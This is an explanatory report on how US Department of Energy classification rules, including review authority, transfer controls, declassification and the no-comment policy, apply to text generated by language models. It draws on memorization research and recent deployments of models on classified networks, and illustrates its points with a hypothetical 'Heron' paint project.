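An analyst might write in a summary, "The panels dried in nine days. We loaded the rack twice, with seven panels each time." The nine days come from a reviewed field, but the program did not print these sentences, so the officer's determination does not cover them. The summary is a new document in a classified subject area, so a derivative classifier must review it. The classifier would mark it Secret Restricted Data because two loads of seven reveal the total of fourteen panels.

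### Moving a result to an unclassified system

Even after a classifier finds that a file is unclassified, its author may not use just any method to copy it to an unclassified computer. At Sandia National Laboratories, staff must send such files through an "Authorized Transfer Point" and follow approved processes, whether they use a network or removable media.

Sandia's staff must do potentially classified work on approved classified computers. An engineer with an unreviewed result must therefore prepare the file on the classified system and have it reviewed before transferring it. Typing the result into an ordinary laptop and asking for a review afterwards would break this rule.

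The technical controls are necessary partly because a file can contain more than a reviewer sees. Computers store files in blocks of fixed size, and the unused space at the end of the last block can contain leftover data from the computer's memory, some of which may be classified. A classifier who reads "nine days" on the screen would not see this leftover data. Spreadsheets may also have hidden columns, and documents may contain earlier versions of the text. A plain text file containing a single number is much easier to check.

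Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has a File Interchange Service for moving files between its unclassified and classified networks. According to the service's request form, any user can start a transfer from the unclassified network to the main classified one. To send files in the other direction, a user must belong to a pool with derivative classifiers. A classifier reviews the content of each file, and the file moves to the unclassified network only if the classifier finds it unclassified.

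Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has long used human reviewers for these transfers. Its *File Interchange Service (FIS) Manual* dates from when the service used tapes to move files between two dedicated machines, one for each network. The manual already provided for pools of classifiers, a separate review area and software for inspecting files.

It is unclear whether a consistent-output determination could replace the individual review at a transfer point. The order's exception covers printed output, and a laboratory would have good reason to be stricter about electronic files. A wrongly unmarked sheet of paper may stay in one office, but a file on an unclassified network can reach many people before anyone notices the mistake.

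A file that has reached the unclassified network may still need further review before publication. The Livermore form states that authors are still responsible for the reviews required before distribution outside the laboratory, and public release requires a reviewer with specific authority.

### Two reviewers for declassification

A single classifier can determine that new output is unclassified. Once a classifier has determined that output is classified, the order requires two reviewers to declassify it. Both must know the subject, and the second must be a derivative declassifier.

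A laboratory's own Classification Officer appoints its derivative classifiers, but higher-level officials appoint derivative declassifiers. The director of the Office of Classification appoints them for most of the department, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for the weapons laboratories, has its own official for this. Candidates need a degree or work experience in a relevant field. At Sandia National Laboratories, all the derivative declassifiers work in the Classification Office.

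The order does not explain why it requires a second reviewer, but there are two likely reasons. First, a trained person has already decided that the document contains classified information, so if a reviewer declassifies it and the guidance has not changed, one of them is wrong. Second, a wrongful release cannot be undone. The second review is useful only if the reviewer reads the document, since someone who just countersigns would repeat the first reviewer's mistakes.

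A working paper with a system-high marking does not need this procedure, because nobody has yet determined that it contains anything classified. One derivative classifier can review it and find it unclassified. Putting final classified markings on output just to be safe is therefore a mistake, because removing them later takes more people.

The two-person rule also applies to redacted versions of classified documents. Suppose a classifier has marked the thirteen-field Drybrush page Secret Restricted Data, and an engineer deletes the total amount of paint. The redacted page still needs two reviewers, even though the officer had already found the twelve remaining fields consistently unclassified. If the engineer instead runs the original version of Drybrush again, the new page has the same twelve fields but needs no individual review.

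This difference makes some sense. A redacted page originally contained classified information, and the person who edited it may have missed some. The new printout never contained the total. In either case, the Keystone Principle bars the engineer from sending the total separately.

Part 1045 is less strict about some redactions. Under section 1045.150, a derivative classifier may remove marked RD portions from a document if the classifier's own agency produced it and the document is portion marked and not intended for public release. An authorized person must then review what is left. A typical simulation printout would not qualify unless someone had marked each portion. Laboratories under Order 475.2B must also follow that order's stricter two-person rule.

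After declassification, the document must show who declassified it, which guide they used and the date. The old markings must be crossed out but remain legible. The notifications are the same as when a marking is raised, and the derivative declassifier has 75 days to start them.

A laboratory can avoid much of this work by separating the results when it first writes a report. Under the order, it can remove a complete section of a classified report and use it as a separate document without another classification review, provided the section is marked unclassified throughout and is not for public release. An engineer who expects to share the drying times could therefore put them in their own appendix, and would then need only the approved transfer process to move it to an unclassified system. Part 1045 similarly recommends putting the RD in a classified addendum when it is important to make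 as much information as possible public or to simplify handling.

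## Why is generated text harder to classify than simulation output?

The Classification Officer could clear every future Drybrush page in advance because that program prints only twelve fixed fields. A language model trained on the Heron files answers an engineer's question with a free-form paragraph, which may be about paint, delivery dates, another project or all of these. The consistent-output exception therefore cannot apply, and a derivative classifier has to read the paragraph before it can become a final document.

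### Fixed fields and free sentences

Drybrush prints the same headings on every page. In a conversation with a language model, the closest thing to a heading is the user's prompt, which is different each time. If an engineer asks whether Heron has fourteen painted panels and the model answers "Yes", that word reveals the number of panels, which is Secret Restricted Data. The same word would be harmless as an answer to most questions, so the classifier has to read the prompt too, and often the rest of the conversation.

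Generated text can also fall under far more guidance than simulation output. In a review of its classification guidance, the Department of Energy (2022) counted 128 guides, 88 of which contained 3,374 topics on National Security Information alone. A simulation's programmers limit its output to a few subjects when they choose the fields. But a generated paragraph about Heron might mention the paint, the truck that delivers it and a foreign supplier, and each could fall under a different guide. A classifier whose appointment covers only paint would have to pass the paragraph to someone else.

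An undated post on a Canisius University blog compares language models with older inference software, which derived new facts by applying rules that people had written. The list of rules was short enough for people to check that it would not produce anything too sensitive. Nobody can check all of a language model's possible answers in advance. A vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments allows about 10^470 sequences of 100 fragments. Most are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are far too many to list.

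A simulation also leaves a record of how it reached a result. If a classifier doubts a number, the engineer can find the input file and the table of material properties behind it, change one of them and run the program again. A laboratory can record a model's prompt, weights and random settings as well, and can usually generate the same paragraph again from them, but that record doesn't show which training documents a sentence came from. *Are LLMs Too Smart for Their Own Good?* (Ahmadi, Green and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a defense contractor, explains that one document affects millions or even billions of weights, in a way that is extremely difficult or impossible to track.

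A generated sentence usually has no identifiable source document whose marking could carry over. The eCFR definition of a source document is broad enough to help in principle, since it covers information "incorporated, paraphrased, restated, or generated in new form". But the classifier would still have to find the document, and the document would have to be portion marked. Possible sources are easier to identify when a system places reports in the prompt, because its software can log which ones it supplied. Even then, the model may mix facts from those reports with facts from its training.

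Classifiers normally work from guides, which makes the lack of a source less of a problem. It matters most when the guide leaves room for doubt. For example, a classifier who is unsure whether a drying time identifies a particular paint would normally ask the author where the figure came from.

### Recall, paraphrase, association and new ideas

Part 1045 defines matter without regard to who or what produced it, so the treatment of generated text depends on its content. Suppose a laboratory has trained a model on all of Heron's files, classified and unclassified. The table lists four hypothetical outputs.

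| Kind of output | Example | Treatment under existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | "The workshop has repainted all fourteen Heron panels", copied from a classified report | Secret Restricted Data, under the topic on the number of panels |
| Paraphrase | "Heron's panels fill two racks of seven, and all have new paint" | Secret Restricted Data, under the same topic |
| Association | "The Heron panels are Marlin Gray", combined from an unclassified stock list and an unclassified newsletter | Confidential Restricted Data, under the topic on named paints |
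| New idea | "Polished panels would not need paint" | No topic applies, so staff protect it as at least Secret Restricted Data and refer it |

Verbatim recall is legally the simplest of these, because copying a fact does not change its classification. In practice, though, the copy usually lacks the original's markings. A model trained on thousands of marked pages may also generate markings of its own. A generated "Secret" or "Unclassified" marking has no authority and has to be reviewed like the rest of the text, because only a derivative classifier can apply or authorize the markings on a finished document.

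A paraphrase is classified the same way as recalled text, but it is harder to spot. If the text describes two racks of seven panels each, the classifier has to multiply to get the total of fourteen, and a longer text could spread those numbers over several pages.

A model trained entirely on unclassified documents can still generate a classified association by combining information from documents that are each harmless. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that the model's answers are unclassified, even if all its training data is.

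The two halves of an association may also appear in separate answers. Suppose a user asks on Monday which paints the workshop stocks, and on Tuesday what it has painted lately. Neither answer is classified, but together they link Marlin Gray to Heron. Part 1045 defines matter as "any combination" of documents and electronic data, but it doesn't specify whether a classifier should review a single answer, a whole conversation or everything the model has generated for that user. Any of these could be a reasonable reading. The Keystone Principle would apply to a user who asked for the halves separately to avoid a review. Whether it applies to a user with no such plan is unclear, as it is for two unwitting authors.

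A new idea goes to the director of the Office of Classification for an initial determination. Sinkula adds that some guides include topics for this situation, which require classifiers to protect certain new developments at the highest level and category and refer them. Under Part 1045, the director can classify new information even in a declassified subject area, unless the information is already widespread in the open literature.

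These rules were probably written with occasional discoveries in mind, but a model can generate a dozen untested suggestions in one answer, and nobody may ever pursue any of them. A proposal for a design plainly concerns design, so a cautious classifier would refer it, although one could argue that an untested suggestion isn't "data".

The classifier often can't tell whether a generated statement is new or recalled. For example, the model may have produced "Polished panels would not need paint" on its own, or recalled it from a report on another project that a different guide covers. The classifier can settle the question in minutes with the right guide if the statement is recalled, but the answer may take months if it is new.

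### How much training text do models reproduce?

The closest published parallel to a language model trained on weapons data is in medicine, where developers train general models further on specialist text. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how often such models' output contained 30 consecutive word fragments, roughly twenty words, that exactly matched the training text. A medical model with 7 billion weights did this in about 10% of tests on clinical guidelines, compared with about 1% for the general model it started from. A medical model ten times larger did it in about 22%. On research abstracts and articles, both medical models did it in less than 1% of tests.

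Much of the recalled text was trivial. Li and colleagues read 400 of the longer matches from the guidelines, and 192 were copies of the same website disclaimer. Weapons reports also contain plenty of standard wording, so a laboratory could not treat a recall rate as the rate at which its model discloses secrets.

Results from hospital records were more worrying, with models trained on 10,000 patient records regenerating 3,192 pieces of legally protected health information. The researchers also read 200 outputs and found 98 cases of potentially sensitive information, such as family relationships and treatment details, that fell outside the standard definitions. A reviewer working only from a checklist would have missed them. Up to 87% of what the models had memorized in specialist training remained after later training on other tasks, so a laboratory could not rely on the final stages of training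 to remove it.

A laboratory's failure to extract something from a model also doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorized it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested commercial models on fourteen books. For one model, a different way of prompting greatly changed the amount of text recovered. The paper treats its results as a loose lower bound on what the models had memorized.

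*Apertus* (2025) describes a way to reduce verbatim copying during training. The developers of this family of open models changed the training calculation so that it skipped some fragments of each passage. They also inserted passages from old books into the training data, some of them many times. Verbatim recall stayed at the level expected of a model that had never seen the passages, however often they were repeated. A weapons laboratory that trained its own model this way could probably reduce copying a good deal.

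Less copying does not necessarily mean less disclosure, because a paraphrase has the same classification as the original. *FictionalQA* (2025), which uses invented facts to study how models learn, reports that models very often learn a fact without memorizing any document that contains it. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes an exploratory test on a small model, in which a technique reduced exact reproduction but the share of outputs that resembled the original in meaning without copying it rose from 31% to 36%. The measure can't separate leaked information from ordinary similarity, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a laboratory should test for copying and paraphrase separately.

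A fact may affect a model after only a few repetitions in its training data. *Hubble* (2025) took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and put one of each pair into the training data. Models began to favor the inserted version after as few as four repetitions. This test measures a slight preference for a wording, which is far weaker than the ability to state the fact unprompted. But a weapons archive may well repeat the same number that often in drafts, final reports, briefings and emails.

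### Inference and tracing

It is harder to show that models combine facts scattered across their training documents. Ahmadi and colleagues took fifteen design documents for one of their company's programs and treated the name of a software tool as the secret. They removed about 70% of the references to it, then trained a model on questions and answers drawn from the documents. When they asked which software the company had used, the model named the tool. They concluded that the documents still held enough information for the model to answer. But about 30% of the references remained, so the model may simply have recalled one of them. The researchers also tested the model with only one question.

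The Canisius post has a clearer but less relevant example of inference. Its author gave a chatbot descriptions of two invented animals and asked a question that required both. The chatbot suggested that one animal might not welcome the other's barking, which neither description stated. Both descriptions were in the conversation, so the model did not have to connect them through its training. A laboratory whose software places reports in the prompt should expect associations of this kind. It would be prudent to assume that a model can also make such associations between facts it learned in training.

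Evidence on tracing generated text to its sources comes mostly from searches for matching text. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave models ordinary writing tasks and compared the answers with ten terabytes of web text. On average, 8% to 15% of the generated text consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. The median for human writers was zero. Explanations and tutorials overlapped with the web at least three times as much as creative writing did, which matters here because engineers mostly ask for explanations.

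A match did not establish where the text came from, because a string of 50 characters can be a stock phrase and some answers combined snippets from several websites. The companies had also not disclosed their training data, so the researchers could only search a substitute. The models were from 2024, and later ones may behave differently.

A weapons laboratory could search the documents it used for training. The search would find most verbatim recall but miss many paraphrases and associations. Even a correct match may not settle the classification. If the matching report is classified but has no portion markings, the derivative classifier still doesn't know whether the matched sentence is classified. If the report is unclassified, the sentence may still form a classified association with the rest of the answer.

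### False statements

Language models also generate false statements that look like true ones. Suppose the Heron model generates "Heron has sixteen painted panels", when the real number is fourteen. The definitions in Part 1045 do not settle whether the false statement is Restricted Data.

There is a good case for treating the incorrect number, sixteen, as Restricted Data. The legal definition covers "all data" concerning weapon design and does not require the data to be accurate. The guide topic on the number of panels applies to sixteen as well as to fourteen. The error may also be informative, because a reader who knows that the model was trained on Heron's files could reasonably guess that the real number is closer to sixteen than to a hundred.

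If classifiers marked only the true statements, readers could infer that the unmarked ones were false. An outsider who already knew that Heron had between twelve and sixteen panels could work out the right number once classifiers had cleared the four wrong ones. Classifiers would also have to look up the true value behind every claim, including claims on subjects where they don't have access to it.

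On the other hand, Part 1045 defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge". An invented number is neither a fact nor knowledge, though one could call it data. A false design might also fail the undue-risk test, since it might only waste an adversary's time. If every false statement about weapons were Restricted Data, the category would include passages in thrillers, students' wrong guesses and the mistakes of public chatbots.

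These objections are strongest when the author has no access to classified information, since a stranger's guess of sixteen reveals nothing about Heron. They are weaker for a model trained on the Heron files, because its errors may depend on the truth. Also, the director applies the test of undue risk, and a derivative classifier who finds a matching topic doesn't reapply it to each number. The safer practice for such a model's text is to classify a false statement as if it were true, at least until the Office of Classification issues guidance. The drawback is that some worthless text gets the same protection as real secrets.

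### The no-comment rule

The concern about revealing what is false also underlies section 1045.65, the rule against confirming Restricted Data that appears in the open literature. The Department of Energy's classification bulletin GEN-16, *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014), defines a comment as any activity that would let an unauthorized person locate classified information or confirm that it is classified or accurate.

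A comment can therefore be implicit. In a training briefing on the bulletin, the Department of Energy (2014) explains that an employee may send a colleague a link to an article that contains classified information, but may not add the note "Check out paragraph 3". An employee who calls a published weapon yield far too low, or a published design a joke, has also commented on its accuracy.

The rule applies to people, and a model is not a person under Part 1045. But if laboratory staff gave uncleared users access to a model trained on weapons data, they would probably be carrying out an activity that lets those users confirm classified information. Suppose an uncleared user asks the model whether a newspaper is right that Heron has twelve painted panels. If the model generates "the real number is higher", it has helped the user get closer to the correct number, fourteen. If the newspaper had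 printed fourteen, a "yes" would have confirmed it.

Refusing to answer can itself reveal classified information. The briefing describes an official who is asked whether there are nuclear weapons in each of three countries. The official answers "No", "No" and "No comment", and the last answer gives the secret away. A model trained to refuse only when the true answer is classified would produce the same pattern, and its users could ask many more questions than a reporter at a press conference. The department advises declining to comment on the whole type of information. A model that followed this advice would have to refuse many questions with unclassified answers, which would make it less useful.

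Some comments would be harder to notice. If a model summarizes the newspaper article and replaces twelve with fourteen, the summary discloses the number without showing that it made a correction. The bulletin warns that even basic summaries of news articles may be comments, depending on their content. It also forbids employees from making collections limited to publications that contain classified information. A generated list of the most accurate articles about Heron could come close to being such a collection.

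An answer to a cleared user with a need to know is not a comment under the bulletin's definition, because the user is authorized to receive the information, but the answer may still be classified. If an employee annotates an article to show that a passage is accurate, a derivative classifier must review the annotated copy and mark it at the level of the information. A note generated by a model should be treated the same way. Sinkula describes a similar rule for foreign nuclear programs, under which a technical evaluation by a US government asset is Restricted Data if it uses US Restricted Data to assess the foreign information. A model trained on weapons data could therefore generate Restricted Data by assessing a public foreign report.

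A generated sentence would need review even if it were traced to a newspaper, because the review requirement extends to text copied from the open literature. If a cleared engineer copies a commercial chatbot's answer on a classified subject into a laboratory report, the requirement applies even if the chatbot was trained only on public text. Using the chatbot's feedback buttons to rate an answer as accurate could well count as a comment, because it would confirm the information to the company that runs the chatbot.

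Collecting the training data creates a further difficulty. Under the bulletin, if a document in the open literature has classification markings and no clear sign of declassification, employees must not save it on an unclassified system. A laboratory that downloads web pages in bulk to train a model could easily save such documents by accident.

### The comparison with human experts

Human experts also write free text from memory, forget where they read things and make mistakes, and classifiers review their work every day. The comparison largely holds for single answers. If an engineer on Heron asks a model for a paragraph about drying paint, a classifier can review it in much the same way as a memo. Human review works well enough for the Department of Energy to rely on it, though it isn't perfect. The department's *Classification Policy, Guidance & Reports* page mentions quarterly reports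 to congressional committees on inadvertent releases.

Classification review of human-written documents works partly because the author screens the document before the classifier sees it. Everyone with access to Restricted Data has been trained on what may be classified. A careful engineer leaves out details that a memo doesn't need and points out the doubtful ones. Ahmadi and colleagues note that cleared employees have also passed background checks and risk losing their jobs, or worse, if they disclose secrets. A model doesn't face these penalties, and the safeguards that developers add to it sometimes fail.

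If an engineer wrote the text, a classifier can also ask where "nine days" came from, and the engineer can usually find the test report. If a model wrote it, the model's answer would be more generated text, which may cite a report that doesn't exist.

The most important difference may be what the author has read. Engineers see only the classified information that their work requires, and Sinkula describes categories of weapons data that employees can see only if a site coordinator arranges access. A memo from a paint engineer is therefore unlikely to contain secrets about how a weapon prevents unauthorized use. A model trained on a whole archive could combine facts that no single employee was allowed to see together. A paint classifier reviewing the text might not recognize the association, because they would never have seen the facts from outside their field.

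The engineer who asked for the text can make up for some of this by checking each fact, deleting whatever the document doesn't need and telling the classifier where the remaining facts came from, as an author would. To do that, the engineer needs to know the subject about as well as if they had written the text themselves, and people often use a model because they don't know the subject that well.

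## Who may review generated text, and who does so now?

Even an engineer who has checked every fact in a generated paragraph may decide its classification only if the laboratory has appointed that engineer as a derivative classifier. The rules assign this authority based on what will be done with the text next and where its information came from.

| Situation | Who has authority |
|---|---|
| Someone saves unreviewed text on a classified system | The user, who marks it as a working paper |
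| The text becomes a final document for internal use | A derivative classifier appointed for the subject |
| Someone wants to publish it | The laboratory's Classification Officer, or a derivative classifier with written authority for such reviews |
| No guidance covers the information | The director of the Office of Classification |
| Someone proposes declassifying information that is already Restricted Data (RD) | The Department of Energy's director of environment, health, safety and security |
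| A private person or company generated the information without a government contract | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy |

The user's authority is the narrowest. It covers a precautionary marking, and it does not extend to deciding that the text is unclassified.

### How someone becomes a derivative classifier

At Los Alamos, a line manager nominates an employee for named subject areas. According to Sinkula, the candidate needs a Q clearance, the Department of Energy's clearance for highly sensitive nuclear information, and must show competence in the subjects and familiarity with their guides. The candidate then takes a course and passes a test on classification principles, and the Classification Officer appoints the candidate in writing.

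Department of Energy Order 475.2B requires a derivative classifier to be competent in the subject and familiar with classification policy. It does not require a relevant degree or work experience, as it does for a Classification Officer. The appointing official judges the classifier's competence, so the standard may vary between laboratories.

Part 1045 requires retraining every two years. The training covers the use of guidance, what to do when there is none, the limits on removing RD from a document, and markings. Los Alamos adds an annual refresher and a new test every two years. Under the order, a classifier who misses the two-year deadline loses the authority until they finish the training, and the appointing official must end the appointment if they still have not finished it after another 90 days. The required subjects do not include generated text, although a laboratory could add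 it to its own course.

Classifiers cannot delegate their authority. A Classification Officer may delegate duties such as teaching the course or compiling statistics, but not the authority to classify. If a language model doubles the amount of text that needs review, the officer can appoint more classifiers, who must each meet the same requirements.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (2022) describes a Los Alamos employee who reviewed and marked five documents without being appointed as a derivative classifier. A manager had shown the employee an unofficial list of classifiers that included the employee's name. The employee had also taken a course that authorized people to classify emails, and wrongly believed that this authorization covered other documents. An authorized classifier later checked all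 five documents and agreed with the markings, but the laboratory found that the employee had broken its procedures.

The laboratory had two online systems that let authors choose only authorized reviewers. Documents for internal use did not have to go through either system, and the annual quality check did not cover all of them. The laboratory agreed to widen the check by September 2022. Much of the text that engineers generate with a model will probably be for internal use too, so a laboratory that deploys one should make sure its users choose reviewers from the official list.

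### When one answer needs several reviewers

Suppose an engineer on the imaginary Heron project asks a model what to tell the shipping office about the next delivery. It generates this answer:

> The workshop will finish repainting the Heron panels on Friday. A truck can take them to the north shed, where one guard holds the key at night. Another country stores its panels the same way.

The repainting date and the shed's location belong to the Heron project, so a classifier appointed for Heron can review them. The guard and the key come under safeguards and security, a separate subject area with its own classifiers.

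The last sentence needs a derivative classifier with authority over RD, and probably one who knows Heron, because the words "the same way" also reveal how the Heron panels are stored. If the sentence concerned only another country's nuclear program, it might be Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information, which anyone with the right training may classify without a written appointment. According to the eCFR text, however, that category excludes evaluations that could reveal RD about US programs.

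Under the Los Alamos handbook, classifiers may not classify a document that contains information outside their areas, so the Heron classifier can't mark the whole answer and ignore the guard. At least two people have to review the answer, and then someone has to set one marking for the whole document. The authority block identifies the person who classified the document, so that person may have to sign a decision that depends partly on a colleague's judgment.

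Both reviewers may miss an association between the two subjects. The delivery date might look harmless to the Heron classifier, and the guard's hours might look routine to the security classifier, but together they show when the panels are least protected. The Classification Officer's staff are probably best placed to look for such combinations, because they deal with questions from across the laboratory.

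An appointment also limits whose documents a classifier may review. If a Sandia engineer uses a model on a Los Alamos computer, the model's answer is most naturally a Sandia document, because the employee who originates a document has the duty to get it reviewed. To review it, a Los Alamos classifier would need an appointment that covers Sandia's documents, and Sandia's Classification Officer would have to agree to that appointment. Part 1045 is more flexible between agencies because it lets a classifier appointed by one agency work in the same subject areas for any other agency that accepts the appointment.

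### Could an AI developer's employees qualify?

Contractors' employees already do much of this work. The contractor Triad National Security runs Los Alamos for the government and employs the laboratory's classifiers.

An AI developer's cleared staff could also qualify as classifiers. Part 1045 lets any contractor's employee serve as one with a written appointment, and it defines contractors to include commercial companies at every level of subcontracting. If a developer supplied a model to Los Alamos as a subcontractor, the laboratory's Classification Officer could probably appoint some of the developer's employees. If the developer had its own contract with the department and the work might generate classified information, the developer would need a Classification Officer, who could come from outside the company.

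The main obstacle is that the order requires competence in the classified subject, and an engineer who understands how a model generates text may know nothing about how Heron's panels are painted. A developer could hire a retired weapons designer, who would be a much stronger candidate, but the appointment would still be unusual at Los Alamos, where classifiers are almost always senior, full-time laboratory employees.

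The new classifier would also need the guides. Part 1045 limits guides to people with a need to know, and a laboratory might hesitate to give a supplier detailed lists of what is secret.

A developer's employee would also have a conflict of interest, because the employer could lose its contract if the employee often found that a model disclosed classified information. Laboratory classifiers have a milder conflict, since they review documents that their own employer wants to use or publish. The order's appointment rules require competence and reliability but do not mention conflicts of interest.

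A laboratory would probably gain more by having the developer's staff advise its classifiers, who would still make the decisions. The staff could show which reports the software had placed in a prompt, or whether it had cut off part of an answer.

### Publication

Under Part 1045, only the director of the Office of Classification and officials whom the department has authorized may review material for public release. Order 475.2B gives that authority to Classification Officers and to derivative classifiers authorized in writing. The rule covers web pages, material for news organizations, and documents or testimony for Congress. At Los Alamos, the Classification Office also reviews technical information in potentially classified subjects before anyone distributes it widely.

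A classifier's ordinary appointment is not enough to approve a document for publication, even if the classifier has already found it unclassified for internal use. A second review makes sense because the readers are no longer just cleared colleagues, who could return a wrongly marked memo and report the mistake.

This rule would make a public chatbot almost unworkable for a weapons laboratory. If the laboratory trained a model on Heron's files and put the model on its website, each answer about Heron would be a new document in a classified subject area, intended for the public. The Classification Officer or an authorized classifier would have to review the answer before the visitor could see it.

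### Text generated by private companies

If a company trains a model on public text, without a government contract, and the model generates a new fact about nuclear weapon design, section 1045.90 reserves the decision to classify the company's information for the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. Neither a derivative classifier nor the director of the Office of Classification can make that decision.

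The rule is probably so strict because the decision restricts work that the government neither paid for nor owns. The public notice that follows must protect the private party's interests as well as national security. The Secretary could use this procedure for an occasional invention, but not to screen a commercial chatbot's daily output.

Part 1045 defines government information to include anything produced for the government or under its control. If a company runs its model for the Department of Energy under a contract, derivative classifiers review the answers from that work, but not identical answers the company gives its ordinary customers.

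Part 1045 is unclear about whether a private company must ask for a review before publishing. Section 1045.125 applies to "any person", including a corporation, who generates matter that potentially contains Restricted Data and intends to release it. Read literally, this would require a chatbot company to submit many answers about nuclear weapons to the Department of Energy, and a novelist to submit a thriller about them. The separate procedure for private information suggests a narrower reading, under which private work is not subject to routine review unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary acts. The regulation does not explain how the two provisions fit together.

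### Models on classified networks

The weapons laboratories already run commercial language models on classified computers. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would move its Venado supercomputer to a classified network and share it with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025) reported that by August 2025 Venado was on that network and running OpenAI's o-series models, which generate intermediate reasoning before an answer. Planned uses included research on how plutonium ages. The Albuquerque Journal reported that up to 15,000 scientists associated with the national laboratories were to have access.

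A model can run on a classified network without having been trained on classified data. A developer can train it elsewhere and install a copy, whose weights do not change when people ask it classified questions. The classified information enters through prompts and any documents that the software adds to them. NNSA's 2025 announcement does not mention training on classified data or explain who reviews the output. Under the existing rules, the laboratories' derivative classifiers are responsible for reviewing it.

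Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has also offered its staff a service, described in its computing center's presentation *LC AI* (2026), with both commercial models and models whose weights anyone can download. Users can upload documents to a searchable workspace, but the presentation is not evidence that the service runs on a classified network.

FedScoop reported that a separate Livermore agreement made Anthropic's Claude available to up to ten thousand employees. The laboratory also planned to use a more secure version, but still only with unclassified data. Anthropic said other national laboratories could learn from the deployment.

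Engineers also need reviewers on an unclassified system, because the duty to review depends on the subject. If an answer there appears to contain classified information, Sinkula says a classifier with the right authority is to classify it. One without that authority must have it marked as a working paper and refer it to someone qualified. Whoever received the information must alert the security incident team where appropriate.

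The Department of Defense has its own classified systems. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that xAI agreed in February to let the military use its model there, and that Claude had until then been the only model on the systems used for the military's most sensitive work, including weapons development. The claim about Claude concerns only military systems, so it does not conflict with the earlier arrival of OpenAI's models on Venado.

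Fortune (2026) also reports that Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran the software platforms and cloud services that hosted Claude for the military, so several contractors may help deliver a single answer. Their employees do not gain authority to classify that answer merely by running the equipment or holding a clearance.

The weapons laboratories are also acquiring shared classified computing. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service with Amazon Web Services, the first authorized to process Secret Restricted Data across the agency's sites. It will host NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up science with AI, established by executive order in November 2025. The announcement does not name a language model, but if the service makes it easier for laboratories and production plants to exchange text, more generated answers may pass between organizations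 with separate classifiers.

### Plans to train models on classified data

NNSA officials want to train models on classified data. In Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025), Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in one of the agency's programs, said NNSA would need a lasting ability "to train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets".

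The article describes Chandler, a prototype language model that Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore built together. They used federated learning, a method for training one model on data kept in several places. Each laboratory trained a copy on its own data and sent out only the weights. Software then averaged the weights from the three copies and sent the result back to each laboratory for the next round of training.

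The article does not say that the prototype used classified data. If a later version does use it, the weights could carry classified information between laboratories even though the original reports never move. During development, the three teams could probably exchange the weights as working papers, because Part 1045 treats a working group as one originating activity. A final review would be much harder, because a derivative classifier can't read a file of weights like a report, and few people, if any, are likely to hold appointments for every subject in the training data. The researchers plan further work to keep the model from memorizing the data.

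Order 475.2B requires a contractor to identify classification guidance for any department-funded work that may generate classified documents. That is manageable for a project on a narrow subject such as paint, but work on a general model trained on three laboratories' archives might require most of the weapons program's guides.

In December 2025 NNSA asked AI developers, cloud companies, universities and think tanks for information about developing and using AI on classified systems and about preparing data to train it. One aim was to shorten the time it takes to develop nuclear weapons. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) gives 23 January 2026 as the deadline for replies. Such a request is an early step and does not commit an agency to buy or build anything.

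The training data could include simulation results as well as reports. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the laboratories can generate new data through detailed simulations, including simulations of weapons effects. Some of those results may still be working papers that no classifier has read, and their precautionary markings would do little to help someone reviewing a single generated sentence.

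These statements are good evidence that language models run on classified networks and that NNSA intends to train models on classified data, but none announces a finished language model trained on nuclear weapons data.

### Marking rules for AI output

Part 1045 and Order 475.2B have no separate review or marking rule for generated text, so the rules for other documents apply. The front page does not have to identify software that wrote part of the document. A classifier may not know that a paragraph came from a model unless the user mentions it. It would help if laboratories required users to disclose this, because a classifier who knows may want to see the prompt or ask how the user checked the facts.

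Order 475.2B was probably still in force when the Department of Energy issued its new general security order on 5 August 2026. The new order cancels eight older directives but not Order 475.2B, which it lists as a reference with the words "current version". This is stronger evidence than the dates in the department's online catalogue, although the department could have cancelled Order 475.2B later that month.

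Defense and intelligence agencies may label AI output under their own policies, but Part 1045 still applies to any RD in the text. Military personnel and Department of Defense civilian employees need training to classify RD but not a written appointment, while defense contractors need both. Under their own marking directive, intelligence agencies must also follow Part 1045 when they mark RD. Department of Energy Order 475.3 makes the department's intelligence director the main contact for these agencies' questions about using and protecting RD in intelligence products.

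Labeling a passage as AI-generated would not determine its classification or replace a derivative classifier's review.

### One answer from the screen to the newspaper

Suppose the Heron guide classifies the store's location as Confidential Restricted Data, and a security guide classifies the guard's arrangements as Confidential National Security Information. The engineer has just received the answer about the delivery on a system approved for Secret Restricted Data.

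The model's answer already counts as matter while it is on the screen, because Part 1045 covers any presentation of information and the Los Alamos definition of a document includes "visual displays". The engineer may read the answer before a classifier does, provided the system protects it at the highest classification level and category of information it might contain. The engineer might not have a need to know about the guard, but a classification review would not settle that, because other rules govern who may see classified information.

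The engineer then saves the answer as a working paper and marks it Secret Restricted Data as a precaution. This still requires only the engineer's authority.

The next day, the engineer wants to send the answer to the shipping office, which had no part in writing it. The office is therefore outside the originating activity, and the answer needs a final review before release. The Heron classifier finds that the mention of the north shed reveals the store's location, and that the last sentence reveals how Heron's panels are stored. A security classifier reviews the sentence about the guard. The two classifiers agree that the whole document is Confidential Restricted Data, which is lower than the engineer's precautionary marking.

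The engineer could have saved the security classifier's time by deleting the references to the guard and the other country, which the shipping office doesn't need for the delivery. The Heron classifier could then have reviewed the rest without the security classifier. The remaining text would still be Confidential Restricted Data because it has to include the destination for the driver.

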